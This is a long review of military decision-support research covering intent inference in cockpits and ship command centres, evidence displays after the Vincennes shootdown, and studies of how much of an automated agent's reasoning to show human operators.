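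3. It follows the links from those plans to their goals. "Look at it" serves the goal that is already active, so the operator has probably changed the method and kept the goal.
4. If the links lead only to inactive goals, the operator may have adopted a new one. Illuminating the aircraft would suggest either making it turn away or stopping an attack.
5. If no plan in the graph contains the action, the action is unexplained. The operator has made an error or is following a plan that the designers left out.

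Illuminating an aircraft is a step in both the warning and engagement plans, so the software has to estimate how likely each plan is. Suppose that in this situation operators intend a warning 80% of the time and an engagement 20%, and that they illuminate the aircraft in half of warnings and 95% of engagements. After the illumination, the probability of an engagement rises from 20% to 32%. If the operator then assigns a missile, which operators do in 5% of warnings and 95% of engagements, the probability rises to 90%. By then, the operator has nearly finished preparing to fire, so there is little time left for advice about whether to fire.

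Lesh and Etzioni (1995) took the opposite approach, starting with a list of goals and removing those that the observed actions rule out. They tested it on people using the Unix computer system. With 249 types of goal and 22 types of action, it took an average of 1.4 seconds of processor time per action, which would have been fast enough for a command centre even on a 1995 computer. Their method provably removes only goals that are inconsistent with the actions, but it cannot identify the operator's real goal if that goal was never on the list.

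The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme applied intent inference to single-seat fighters. *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor* (Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose, 1995) describes the version that Lockheed led. Two of its five modules assessed the outside situation and the aircraft's systems, two planned the mission and tactics, and one managed the cockpit displays and controls. The planning modules exchanged plans and the pilot's intent with the display module. A wrong inference could therefore affect both the advice the pilot received and the information on the screens.

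### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in the simulator

The US Army extended this work to a two-seat attack and scout helicopter in a five-year, $80 million programme, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Miller (1999) explains in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the programme's software held a network of all the tasks the crew could perform, with the conditions that start and end each one. Before take-off, the developers adapted the network to the mission. In flight, a "crew intent estimator" compared the pilots' actions with the network and revised the list of active tasks if the pilots seemed to be doing something else.

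For example, the helicopter's sensors cannot detect small-arms fire. If the pilots swerve, swing their weapons round and start talking on the radio, the estimator matches this pattern to a task called "actions on contact", the response to an unexpected enemy. The software then rearranges the displays for that task, generally replacing navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols.

The crew could see and correct the system's inferences about their intent. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the current mission context and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the software. If an inferred task was wrong, the pilot could press its button and replace it with another.

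Eight pilots, in four crews, tested the system in a full-mission simulator in February and March 1998, after about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours of classroom training each. Each crew flew two long missions with the associate software and two without it, using the same advanced sensors and automation in all four. The pilots estimated how often the software started "actions on contact", on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Their estimates averaged 4.15 for situations where it should have done so and 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for situations where they meant to continue past the threat.

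A false start could do harm because the software would tend to remove navigation symbols that a crew needs to get past a threat. Even so, the pilots rated the four-button display between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, and all eight left every display function on, though they could have turned any of them off. Miller suggests that predictable behaviour and the button display may have made pilots more tolerant of mistakes.

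Average workload ratings fell from 57 without the associate software to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Little of this drop can confidently be credited to intent inference, because the comparison covered the whole package, including planning tools and display management, and the intent estimator worked for only one task in these tests. Pilots' ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly, but elsewhere they rated themselves about half a point more effective with the associate on a five-point scale.

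### Telling an error from a change of mind

An unexplained action is most troublesome when the operator has departed from an agreed plan. When a pilot turns off course, for example, a warning helps if the pilot has misread the heading but is a nuisance if the pilot is avoiding a storm.

Researchers at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich built the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY) largely around this distinction. *Modelling of Pilot Behaviour Using Petri Nets* (Ruckdeschel and Onken, 1994) describes its pilot model, which represented the rules that commercial pilots follow when carrying out a plan. A Petri net is a diagram in which markers move from one state to the next when set conditions are met. After take-off, for instance, a marker might stay at "airborne, wheels down" until the pilot raises the wheels. If it stays there too long, the pilot has omitted an expected step.

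Robson and colleagues watched CASSY handle a half-hour simulated flight. It gave short advice such as "check heading" when the aircraft left its planned path. When a departure looked deliberate, CASSY handled it differently:

1. It formed hypotheses about what the pilot intended, such as avoiding a thunderstorm.
2. It waited until one hypothesis was the most likely.
3. It asked the pilot whether that was the intention.
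4. If the pilot confirmed it, CASSY changed its stored flight plan, and it judged later actions against the new plan.

*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes the Munich group's military successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), which classified each departure from expected behaviour as either mistaken or intentional. CAMA warned the pilot of errors and proposed corrections. When it judged a departure intentional, it changed its own plan, so the pilot could respond to events and no longer had to explain them to the software.

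An example with invented numbers shows the effect of querying the pilot. Suppose pilots depart from the plan 100 times, 80 times on purpose and 20 by mistake, and the software classifies 90% of each correctly. It issues 26 warnings, 8 of them about deliberate actions. It classes the other 74 departures as intended, though 2 are mistakes. A system like CASSY would query the pilot about all 74, giving the pilot a chance to catch both mistakes. A system like CAMA would not query the pilot about any of them, so both mistakes would become part of the plan and the software would then treat continuing them as correct behaviour.

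Asking the pilot makes most sense when a wrong plan would have serious consequences and the pilot has time to answer. As a compromise, the aid could change the plan without asking but display the change for a few seconds with a button to reverse it.

The trials of both systems went well by the pilots' accounts, but they do not show how often the software misclassified departures, which a designer would also want to know. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports that CASSY's field tests on a research aircraft in June and July 1994 were successful. Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew three CAMA missions in a simulator in 1997 and 1998, with surface-to-air missiles and late changes of route. They judged that CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival.

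Both systems benefited from the detailed plan and standard procedures of a transport flight, which make deviations easy to detect. A ship's aid would lack this advantage because a watch team facing an unknown aircraft has fewer fixed steps, and much of its work is looking, thinking and talking over headsets, which the console does not record.

### Plans stated in advance

A naval force writes much of its plan down before it sails. Arciszewski and de Greef, in *A Smarter Common Operational Picture*, propose storing that plan beside the tracks, on five levels. They call the structure a tactical abstraction hierarchy, and illustrate it with a Dutch task group on its way to land troops:

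| Level | What it contains | In the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goals | The purpose of the operation and the limits on it | Peace enforcement |
| Commander's intent | What the force must bring about to serve that purpose | Relieve a city |
| Plans and missions | The steps, with places and times | Move the force to the next waypoint, and later land and deploy the troops |
| Roles and capabilities | The functions each mission needs | Troop transport, air defence, surface defence, reconnaissance |
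| Platforms | The ships and aircraft, with their positions | The landing ship de Witt, the frigates Tromp and van Speijk, a helicopter |

The commander moves down a level to see how the force will do something, and up a level to see why. If the helicopter breaks down, an ordinary display would only lose its track. With these links, the commander can go up from the helicopter to reconnaissance and the mission of staying aware of the surroundings, then back down to look for another platform that could take over the role.

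The main units in the plan and their roles change between phases. The ships matter most during the transit, and during the landing the troops begin to act and some ships take on other roles. Within a phase, the software can compare planned with actual positions. For example, if the van Speijk should be making 20 knots and is three miles behind its planned position, it is nine minutes late. Arciszewski and de Greef would tolerate small differences like this, but large ones would trigger a reassessment of the situation.

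The hierarchy also stores the enemy's possible actions separately from the force's own plan because the crew can only estimate them. In the example, staff expect a possible attack by small fast boats from the east between 11:00 and 12:00, with an aircraft directing it. The ships then detect a group of vessels to the east, moving at two knots, and an aircraft to the northeast using a search radar. The aircraft closely matches the expected reconnaissance role. The vessels may be attack craft waiting to strike, fishing boats, or attack craft hiding among fishing boats.

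Arciszewski and de Greef reason that the aircraft makes it more likely that the vessels are part of an attack. If the crew thought the chance was 20% beforehand, and such an aircraft is three times as likely to appear when an attack is coming, the chance rises to 43%. This calculation is sound only if the crew identified the aircraft's role from its own behaviour. If they labelled it "reconnaissance" partly because they were expecting an attack, they count that expectation twice. Storing the reasons for each match would let somebody notice the double counting.

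Matching can also produce too many combinations to consider. If each of ten unexplained tracks could fill any of three expected roles or none, there are more than a million. Arciszewski and de Greef suggest using broad categories, limiting the number of explanations when there is little evidence, and adding a catch-all for tracks that fit nothing. They also warn that users may force observations into the few explanations on offer or accept the software's matches too readily. Poor data make both problems worse. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) covers goal recognition with unreliable observations.

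Arciszewski and de Greef checked the model against scenarios and in discussions with naval personnel. They hypothesized that crews would understand events faster and need to talk less, and planned to test this. They acknowledged, however, that entering and updating the higher levels could take considerable work.

### Storing an assumption with the evidence against it

A plan often continues after one of its assumptions has failed, because nobody is watching the assumption. An aid can watch it if the record lists the evidence that would show it to be wrong. In the earlier example of a frigate with five tracks, the operator entered track 3 as neutral at 10:02, when it was flying along an air lane. The full record might be:

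| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Track 3 is keeping to the civil airway |
| Evidence for it | Radar position within 5 miles of the centreline, course along the airway |
| Evidence that defeats it | A position outside the airway, or a course that will take the aircraft outside within two minutes |
| Loss of support | No radar update for 20 seconds |
| What depends on it | The label "neutral" and the plan to leave the aircraft alone |

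Suppose the aircraft flies along the centreline at 6 miles a minute and turns 30 degrees at 10:06:20. It now moves sideways at half its speed:

6 × sin 30° = 3 miles a minute

The aircraft will cross the edge of the airway, five miles away, after 100 seconds, at 10:08. If the software warns only after the new course has lasted ten seconds, the alert comes at 10:06:30. A system that waited for the aircraft to leave the airway would warn 90 seconds later, after the aircraft had flown another nine miles.

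The alert could read "track 3 turning out of airway, neutral label depends on this". It should prompt the operator to reconsider the label without changing it for them, since airliners also leave airways to avoid storms. The software should give a different message when an assumption loses its support, for example because the radar has lost the aircraft. In that case the software no longer has grounds for the assumption, but it has no evidence that the assumption is false.

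Both alerts depend on the operator's own reasons, so either can occur even if the identity the software assigns to the track stays the same. Artificial intelligence researchers have long built programs, called truth maintenance systems, that keep such links between beliefs and reasons. When a reason no longer holds, the program finds every conclusion that depended on it.

Arciszewski and de Greef list three signs of a commercial flight: it follows a civil airway, gives a friendly transponder reply and matches a filed flight plan. An attacker could fake the first two, so the assumption "still in the airway" can be true while the conclusion "airliner" is false. The console should therefore display them separately.

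It is hard to set limits for when evidence should defeat an assumption. Flight 655, for example, left 27 minutes late. If an aid had stored the assumption "this is the scheduled Dubai flight" and allowed for a 15-minute delay, it would have reported that the assumption had failed, making a real airliner look more suspicious. Allowing an hour would have avoided this but made it easier for another aircraft to pass as the scheduled flight. Perhaps a late departure should weaken the match without cancelling it.

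The larger difficulty is that people seldom write down what they take for granted. Probably no one on the Vincennes would have thought to enter "the Mode II reply came from this aircraft" as an assumption. Whenever an operator chooses a label, software could list two or three common assumptions, each of which the operator could accept with one key. The list would miss unusual assumptions, and operators in a hurry might accept it without reading it.

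### Estimating what the operator has seen

An operator who carries on after evidence contradicts an assumption may have considered the evidence and rejected it, or may never have looked at it. Eye tracking can help distinguish these cases.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a simple version with 25 participants, mostly students with military training. Each commanded three simulated drone operators protecting a convoy. When an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, the software added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the participant did not look at the right area within three seconds.

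Overall, participants scored significantly higher with this help, on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, completion time and reports of late air strikes. But the gain was clear only among those who did the unaided trial first. Those who began with the aid scored about the same in both trials. Practice could explain this difference, because it would add to the aid's benefit for people who had the aid second and cancel it for people who had the aid first. If so, the aid helped about as much as one trial's practice. Jei and colleagues also raise the possibility that the aid works best for people who already know the task.

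The cues did not significantly shorten the time to a first decision after an interruption, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. Unobtrusive cues are welcome in a busy command centre, but it is harder to know how the aid worked when participants did not notice them. The tracker covered only the main map, one of several large displays, and could not be properly calibrated for two participants in the aided trial.

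Gaze is also only indirect evidence of what someone has taken in. The captain's adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. An eye tracker might have recorded a glance at the number without showing that he still accepted the report of a descent. A sensible record would therefore mark information as "not looked at", which gaze data can support fairly well, but would not mark anything as "understood".

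DLR (2025), the German aerospace centre, ran a simulator study of a digital assistant called AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots from 29 September to 30 October 2025. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that the team tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and examined workload, situational awareness and trust. Researchers could use these measures to see whether the assistant changed what pilots did. To find out whether it had correctly identified what the pilots wanted, they would also need to compare its plan with the pilots' own statements.

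### Intent in plain language

With language models, a commander can state a plan in a few sentences instead of filling in five levels of a hierarchy. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes two university projects, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that turn spoken or written instructions into structured missions for underwater vehicles. Other researchers are studying how one person could give general guidance to a supervising program, which would then assign roles to a group of vehicles.

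For the landing, a commander might write: "Get the troops ashore by 14:00. Stay out of the fishing grounds unless attacked. I would rather be an hour late than lose an escort." The software has to identify a deadline, a restriction with an exception, and a priority that can override the deadline. It can then generate courses of action and check each against all three. A plan that reaches the beach at 13:50 by leaving the van Speijk behind without cover meets the deadline but goes against the commander's priority.

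CASSY recognised 85 to 90% of voice commands at the first attempt, so about half of all sequences of five commands would have contained a mistake. For safety-critical inputs, it displayed the command it had recognised and waited for the pilot to accept it. This is enough when the risk is a misrecognised command. But a language model can repeat a commander's words perfectly and still produce a plan that violates them, so the commander needs to see how the plan treats each goal and restriction, and preferably a separate program should check the plan.

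It is harder to test whether an aid preserves the operator's intent than whether users like it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) sets out questions for finding failures early in a design. Two of them apply directly to this test, namely whether the same input repeatedly produces the same response, and how much the response changes when the input changes slightly. The paper gives the example of an imaginary aid for air traffic controllers that keeps changing its recommended landing order. Controllers might stop using advice they can't understand in time, or follow it without understanding it.

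To test the software on the landing, evaluators could give it the commander's three sentences 20 times, then 20 rewordings with the same meaning, and count the plans that break a restriction or reverse a priority. The plans could differ as long as they all kept the intent. The software has to preserve each restriction very reliably, because the chance of breaking at least one grows with the number of restrictions. If it preserves each of five restrictions 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it preserves all five only 77% of the time. Even if 20 plans contained no violations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

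Most current evaluations are at an early stage. In work for the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, McMillan, Asquith and Forsey evaluated two AI aids for planning large operations. One of them, the Stakeholder Mapper, helps staff consider how different parties see a situation and might respond. The evaluation was formative, meaning it was meant to help developers improve the design. The next result to look for is how often the finished tool's plans keep to what the commander asked for.

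### Wrong inferences, changed goals and mistaken plans

Intent inference often fails because the software interprets an operator's actions using its own assessment of the situation instead of the operator's. *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors* makes this point about conversation, where earlier models often failed because they assumed that the person acting and the observer had the same beliefs. Suppose an operator sends a helicopter towards a ship that he or she suspects of smuggling, but the software has classified the ship as an ordinary merchant. No plan for merchants includes a helicopter, so the software reports an error about the helicopter, although the disagreement is about the ship. If the software used the operator's entry, "suspect", it would interpret the same action as a normal inspection. Keeping the two assessments separate is therefore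 useful for inferring plans as well as for checking identities.

Operators also change goals while actions are under way. If the software needs three unexpected actions, ten seconds apart, before it infers a new goal, it supports the old one for half a minute. In that time, an aircraft flying at 6 miles a minute covers three miles. A "goal dropped" button would be faster. The software should also link every task it has started to the goal it serves. When a captain decides to follow an aircraft instead of engaging it, the console could then list what it has stopped, such as a missile assignment, and what is still running. If the fire-control radar is still on, the aircraft's pilot may take it for an attack.

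The machine's goal can also change without the operator's knowledge. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, found a common pattern in the cases they reviewed, in which "hidden" mode changes caused the autopilot to interfere with what the pilot was trying to do. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in automatic mode had a similar problem. If the aid had recorded that he intended only to prepare, it could have displayed "this order permits launch" before carrying out the order.

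An aid can infer the operator's plan correctly and still do harm if the plan is a mistake. The Vincennes crew's intention to engage an F-14 would have been easy to infer from their warnings and the captain's request for permission. An aid that cleared the map for combat, as the helicopter's display manager did, might then have highlighted missile ranges and removed the civil airway, hiding evidence that the aircraft was an airliner.

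Designers can exempt evidence that contradicts a plan's main assumptions from automatic clearing of the display. They can also have the software keep checking the plan against higher-level goals. "Engage the F-14" serves the goal of protecting the ship but leaves open whether the plan meets the goal of not killing civilians. The console could therefore keep "inside airway, climbing, no radar emissions" beside the track until someone dealt with it. That line would take up display space and a little of the captain's attention in the last minute before firing.

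## Displaying evidence, recommendations and reasons

A line such as "inside airway, climbing, no radar emissions" gives an officer evidence without identifying the aircraft. An aid could instead recommend an action, such as "hold fire", or display its own conclusion with reasons, such as "probably an airliner, because it is climbing inside an airway". These designs leave the officer with different amounts of thinking to do and lead to different mistakes when the software is wrong.

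### What experienced crews got wrong

The US Navy's TADMUS programme, which grew out of the Vincennes shootdown, spent most of the 1990s working out how to arrange evidence for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Its researchers first recorded the mistakes crews made with ordinary consoles. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports 148 errors in trial sessions with ten teams. In 33 of them, the largest group, the team lost track of the overall situation. In another 21, nobody acted on something a team member had reported.

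*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports a later, more controlled experiment in which six pairs of officers each worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest among the ordinary traffic. The researchers counted only errors that could lead to deaths or significant political embarrassment. The officers made a mean of 14 such errors, apparently per run, and took only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. The scenarios were deliberately crowded and ambiguous, so crews on a normal watch would presumably do better.

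Most of the errors were omissions. Officers let an aircraft come close enough to launch a weapon without taking defensive measures, or never sent a warning that the rules called for. They also sent warnings in error, mostly to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace or at the wrong level of urgency. Officers twice engaged a Mirage F-1 fighter after skipping a required step, such as identifying or warning it.

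Morrison and colleagues attribute many of these errors to limits of memory and attention. Officers mixed up tracks 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and thought warnings the ship had sent to one track had gone to another. Besides sticking to their first assessment, they sometimes judged a track from old intelligence or from what they had concluded about a similar track.

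The consoles made such slips likely because they displayed altitude only as a current number. To notice a descent, an officer cycling through three or four tracks had to remember that one had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with its current 10,000.

### The TADMUS display modules

The designers first planned to hide background traffic, but they later decided against filtering the data. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The first prototype had six modules:

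| Module | What it displays | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected track's speed, course, altitude, bearing and range, and the software's verdict of threat or non-threat | Misreading or forgetting a value |
| Track history | A side view of the track's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Missing a descent, a turn or a change of speed |
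| Response manager | A bar for each preplanned action, from the earliest to the latest range at which it would work, and a pointer at the track's present range | Omitting a warning or a defensive step |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions it requires | Disregarding data that conflict with a first assessment |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares that mark whether each of eight values fits a typical threat | Judging from too few cues |
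| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, with the next action and the latest alert for each | Fixating on one track |

Officers disliked the coloured squares and did not use them as the designers had intended, so the second version dropped them. It added a map linked to the other modules and an arrow beside the altitude to show a climb or descent. It also showed each alert's age instead of its clock time, because officers want to know the age and would otherwise have to work it out.

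The modules contain more than evidence. The track summary includes the software's own assessment, and the priority list is in effect a recommendation about where to look. The response manager comes closest to giving instructions, but these come from the ship's battle orders and the rules of engagement, so it reminds the captain of a plan the crew already has. But if the crew or the software has misjudged the type of aircraft, the module may display the plan for the wrong type.

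### Laying out rival explanations

The "basis for assessment" module draws on research about jurors, who tend to arrange testimony into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it. For each possible conclusion, the software builds an explanation that must account for all the data. If a fact does not fit, the software adds an assumption that would reconcile it with the conclusion.

For example, an aircraft may be flying towards the ship without answering radio warnings and without any radar emissions. The layout for the two conclusions could be:

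| | If it is a threat | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Course towards the ship, no answer to warnings | No radar emissions |
| Evidence against | No radar emissions | Course towards the ship, no answer to warnings |
| Assumptions needed | It carries a weapon, and the pilot has left the radar off | Its route happens to pass over the ship, and its radio cannot receive the warnings |

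An officer can compare the assumptions each conclusion requires and look for one to test. The module also lists missing information. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which displaying the uncertainty about enemy positions made army intelligence analysts less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed.

The designers' own work reveals weaknesses in the layout. It is suited to data that point to one conclusion, but many pieces of data do not. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally not threats and those below 10,000 feet are more suspicious, but an altitude of 15,000 feet is weak evidence either way. If the software puts that altitude in either list, it will seem to count for more than it should.

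The lists also lack weights, so three weak facts can appear to outweigh one strong one. The software could display each fact's Bayes factor beside it. However, attacks are so rare that many of these factors would be guesses, and a precise-looking guess might mislead the operator more than a list without weights.

### The evaluation with eight crews

Morrison and colleagues tested the first prototype with eight teams of experienced officers in a simulated command centre. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

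At set times, the experimenters asked each commanding officer and tactical action officer which tracks mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the officers named significantly more of the critical tracks early in the scenario and midway through it. Near the end, they did similarly well in both conditions, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious. Earlier recognition is still useful because it leaves the officers more options.

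The officers were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats with the prototype, but they did not warn or illuminate more tracks. Some of the experts thought that counting warnings and illuminations was a poor measure, because a captain who understands the situation may choose not to provoke an aircraft. This is plausible, but by that reasoning either more warnings or fewer could count in the prototype's favour.

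Crews with the prototype exchanged less sensor data by voice. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, and fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or electronic emissions when the officers could read the values on the prototype. Clarifications about where a track was on the map did not decrease, because the map and the prototype were not yet linked.

Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. Officers mostly used the track summary, track history and response manager, which suit quick decisions. They used the evidence lists less often, but said the lists helped substantially when data conflicted and there was time to read. Overall, they rated the prototype's usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

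These are good results for the package as a whole, but they leave the value of the evidence lists uncertain. The teams had either every module or none, so the altitude graph alone may have produced much of the benefit. The officers rated the lists highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the researchers do not report how many such attacks occurred in each condition. They compared the prototype with existing consoles, not with a display that recommended actions. They also credit the prototype with greater confidence and lower workload but report no measurements of either.

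One of the officers' requests was to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues explain that officers often reach an intermediate conclusion, such as that a track deserves high priority, and then examine further data in light of it. The prototype arranged evidence around the machine's assessment and gave officers nowhere to record their own, so they had to remember it.

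Later work on the system was less conclusive. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested the second version against three targets. That version met the target for satisfaction, and every participant enjoyed working with it, but it missed the targets for task completion (90%) and ease of use. A navy that relied on users' opinions could have overlooked the tasks they failed to complete.

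Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes the programme's final experiment while it was under way. The experiment was to compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator against eight that had both the display and special training. This design can show whether the combination works, but not how much the display contributes. Five more teams used the display without the training, though mainly to refine the procedure.

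### Status displays and command displays

Human-factors researchers distinguish status displays, which describe the situation, from command displays, which give an instruction without the reasons for it. Hutchins and colleagues class the TADMUS modules as status displays, although they acknowledge that some, such as the response manager, have elements of both. They argue that an officer who reads "engage" has to work backwards from the instruction to the reasons before deciding whether to follow it, whereas a status display lets the officer reason in the usual direction, from the situation to a decision.

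The difference between showing information and recommending an action matters mainly when the aid is wrong. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two approaches in a simulated air defence task. Some participants received an aircraft's identity, some a recommendation about engaging it, and some both. Accurate information helped in either form, but errors did more harm when they came as recommendations. Hutchins and colleagues cite this work to support their view that officers must be able to verify a recommended action when mistakes are so serious.

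Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) found much the same with airline pilots dealing with ice. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

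Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who used them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) give more detail about the same experiment. The aid was right 70% of the time. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases, those with accurate information in 18%, and those with inaccurate information in 89%. If these rates applied throughout, the overall stall rate with the aid would be:

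0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

An aid that was right more than two-thirds of the time would then have caused more stalls than it prevented. To match the unaided pilots' 30% stall rate, it would have to be right about 83% of the time. The published rates combine the two displays, so they do not give a separate threshold for each, but the threshold for the command display is probably higher.

The pilots also had little other evidence to check the aid against. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93% of the 386 pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but they cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit. Some of the harm may therefore have come from this lack of evidence as well as from excessive trust. The designers' proposed cockpit display included a continuously updated estimate of the aid's reliability, which would have given pilots some warning of when to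 doubt it.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) confirmed and qualified these findings in a simulated targeting task, in which participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Reliable aids led to faster decisions, whether they recommended engagements or only organised the information. When an aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it made recommendations. When it was right 60% of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. Displaying information instead of a recommendation thus gave less protection when much of the information was wrong.

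The term "status" covers both measurements, such as "altitude 12,000 feet", and the software's conclusions, such as "tail ice" or "hostile". The Patriot system's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was a conclusion displayed as status, but it had much the same effect as a recommendation because it made firing permissible. Replacing "engage" with "hostile" may therefore achieve little. The operator needs to see the measurements behind the label, which the TADMUS evidence lists provide.

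### The machine's reasons

A widely used scheme for deciding which reasons to display comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapt Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning software that plans or acts with some independence:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its goal, its present state and the action it proposes.
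- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty.

Suppose the agent plans a route for a drone. Level 1 might be "send drone 2 by the northern route", and level 2 "shortest route that avoids the harbour radar". Level 3 might be "arrives in six minutes, with a one-in-five chance of too little fuel to return". An operator who knows that the harbour radar is out of action can see from level 2, but not from level 1 alone, that the detour is unnecessary.

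*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at level 1, eight with level 2 added and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's advice wrong. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose as the display included more levels, but workload and response time did not.

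The result is encouraging, particularly because the agent was wrong so often. But the participants had information they could use to catch its errors, and a crew relying on the same faulty sensor as the software would lack such information.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that showing more of an agent's reasoning can also do harm. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a route-planning agent. In an experiment where the agent's advice was right about two times in three, participants who could see its reasons performed better and showed less automation bias than those who could not. Participants who also saw further details, such as how long ago a report had arrived, performed worse and showed more automation bias than those who saw only the basic reasons. The age of a report is useful only to someone who knows how quickly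 it goes out of date, so extra detail can give people more to interpret without helping them judge the advice.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied a simulated robot that accompanies an infantry squad. They found no significant difference in situation awareness between displays with more and less transparency. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) nevertheless report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. This is hard to reconcile with the results of adding detail in the convoy experiment, unless "more transparent" means more useful reasons and not just more information.

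Displaying uncertainty has had mixed effects too. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study found the interface more usable when it included reasons and uncertainty, but Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that adding uncertainty lowered usability ratings. In some experiments, trust increased only once the display included uncertainty, while in others reasons raised trust and adding uncertainty had no further effect. These results don't settle what to display, because higher trust is an improvement only if the advice is good enough to justify it.

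van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, brought the question closer to a ship's watch. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Understanding such a system is necessary but not sufficient for supervising it. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification*, describes the supervisor's job as evaluating the agent's recommendations, diagnosing problems and knowing when to reject a wrong decision. A test of the last part has to include wrong decisions.

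The original model concerns what the operator should know about the agent. Later versions also cover what information the agent should have about the operator, and a record of the operator's plans and assumptions is useful for this. If the software has a record that the captain assumes a contact is unarmed, it can display only the reason that bears on this assumption.

### Better checking or more agreement

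Findings from 2026 give little reason to expect that explanations alone will make operators check advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations increased only confidence, and *AI Watchdog* rates them below cognitive forcing.

Average accuracy can hide the difference between an explanation that helps operators check the machine's answers and one that only persuades operators to accept them. Suppose a machine correctly identifies 900 of 1,000 tracks, and every track is either hostile or harmless, so an operator who rejects the machine's answer chooses the other one. Without reasons, the operator accepts 80% of the machine's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Persuasive reasons raise both figures to 90%. Reasons that the operator can check raise acceptance of right answers to 85% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 50%.

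| | No reasons | Persuasive reasons | Checkable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 900 | 720 | 810 | 765 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Correct final identities, of 1,000 | 740 | 820 | 815 |

The operator scores highest with persuasive reasons but passes on 90 of the machine's 100 errors. With checkable reasons, the operator scores nearly as high and passes on only 50. The two kinds of explanation would look about equally good in an experiment that measured only average accuracy, and the persuasive kind would look better in one that measured agreement. Evaluators therefore need separate results for the cases where the machine was wrong, and enough of those cases to measure.

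A reason is most useful for checking when the operator can compare it with another source. The operator can check "descending 2,000 feet a minute" if the altitude graph is on the same console, but nobody can check "resembles earlier attacks" by reviewing those attacks while the aircraft approaches. Reasons can also expose an omission. When the agent in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues listed what it had considered, a participant could notice that the latest intelligence report was missing.

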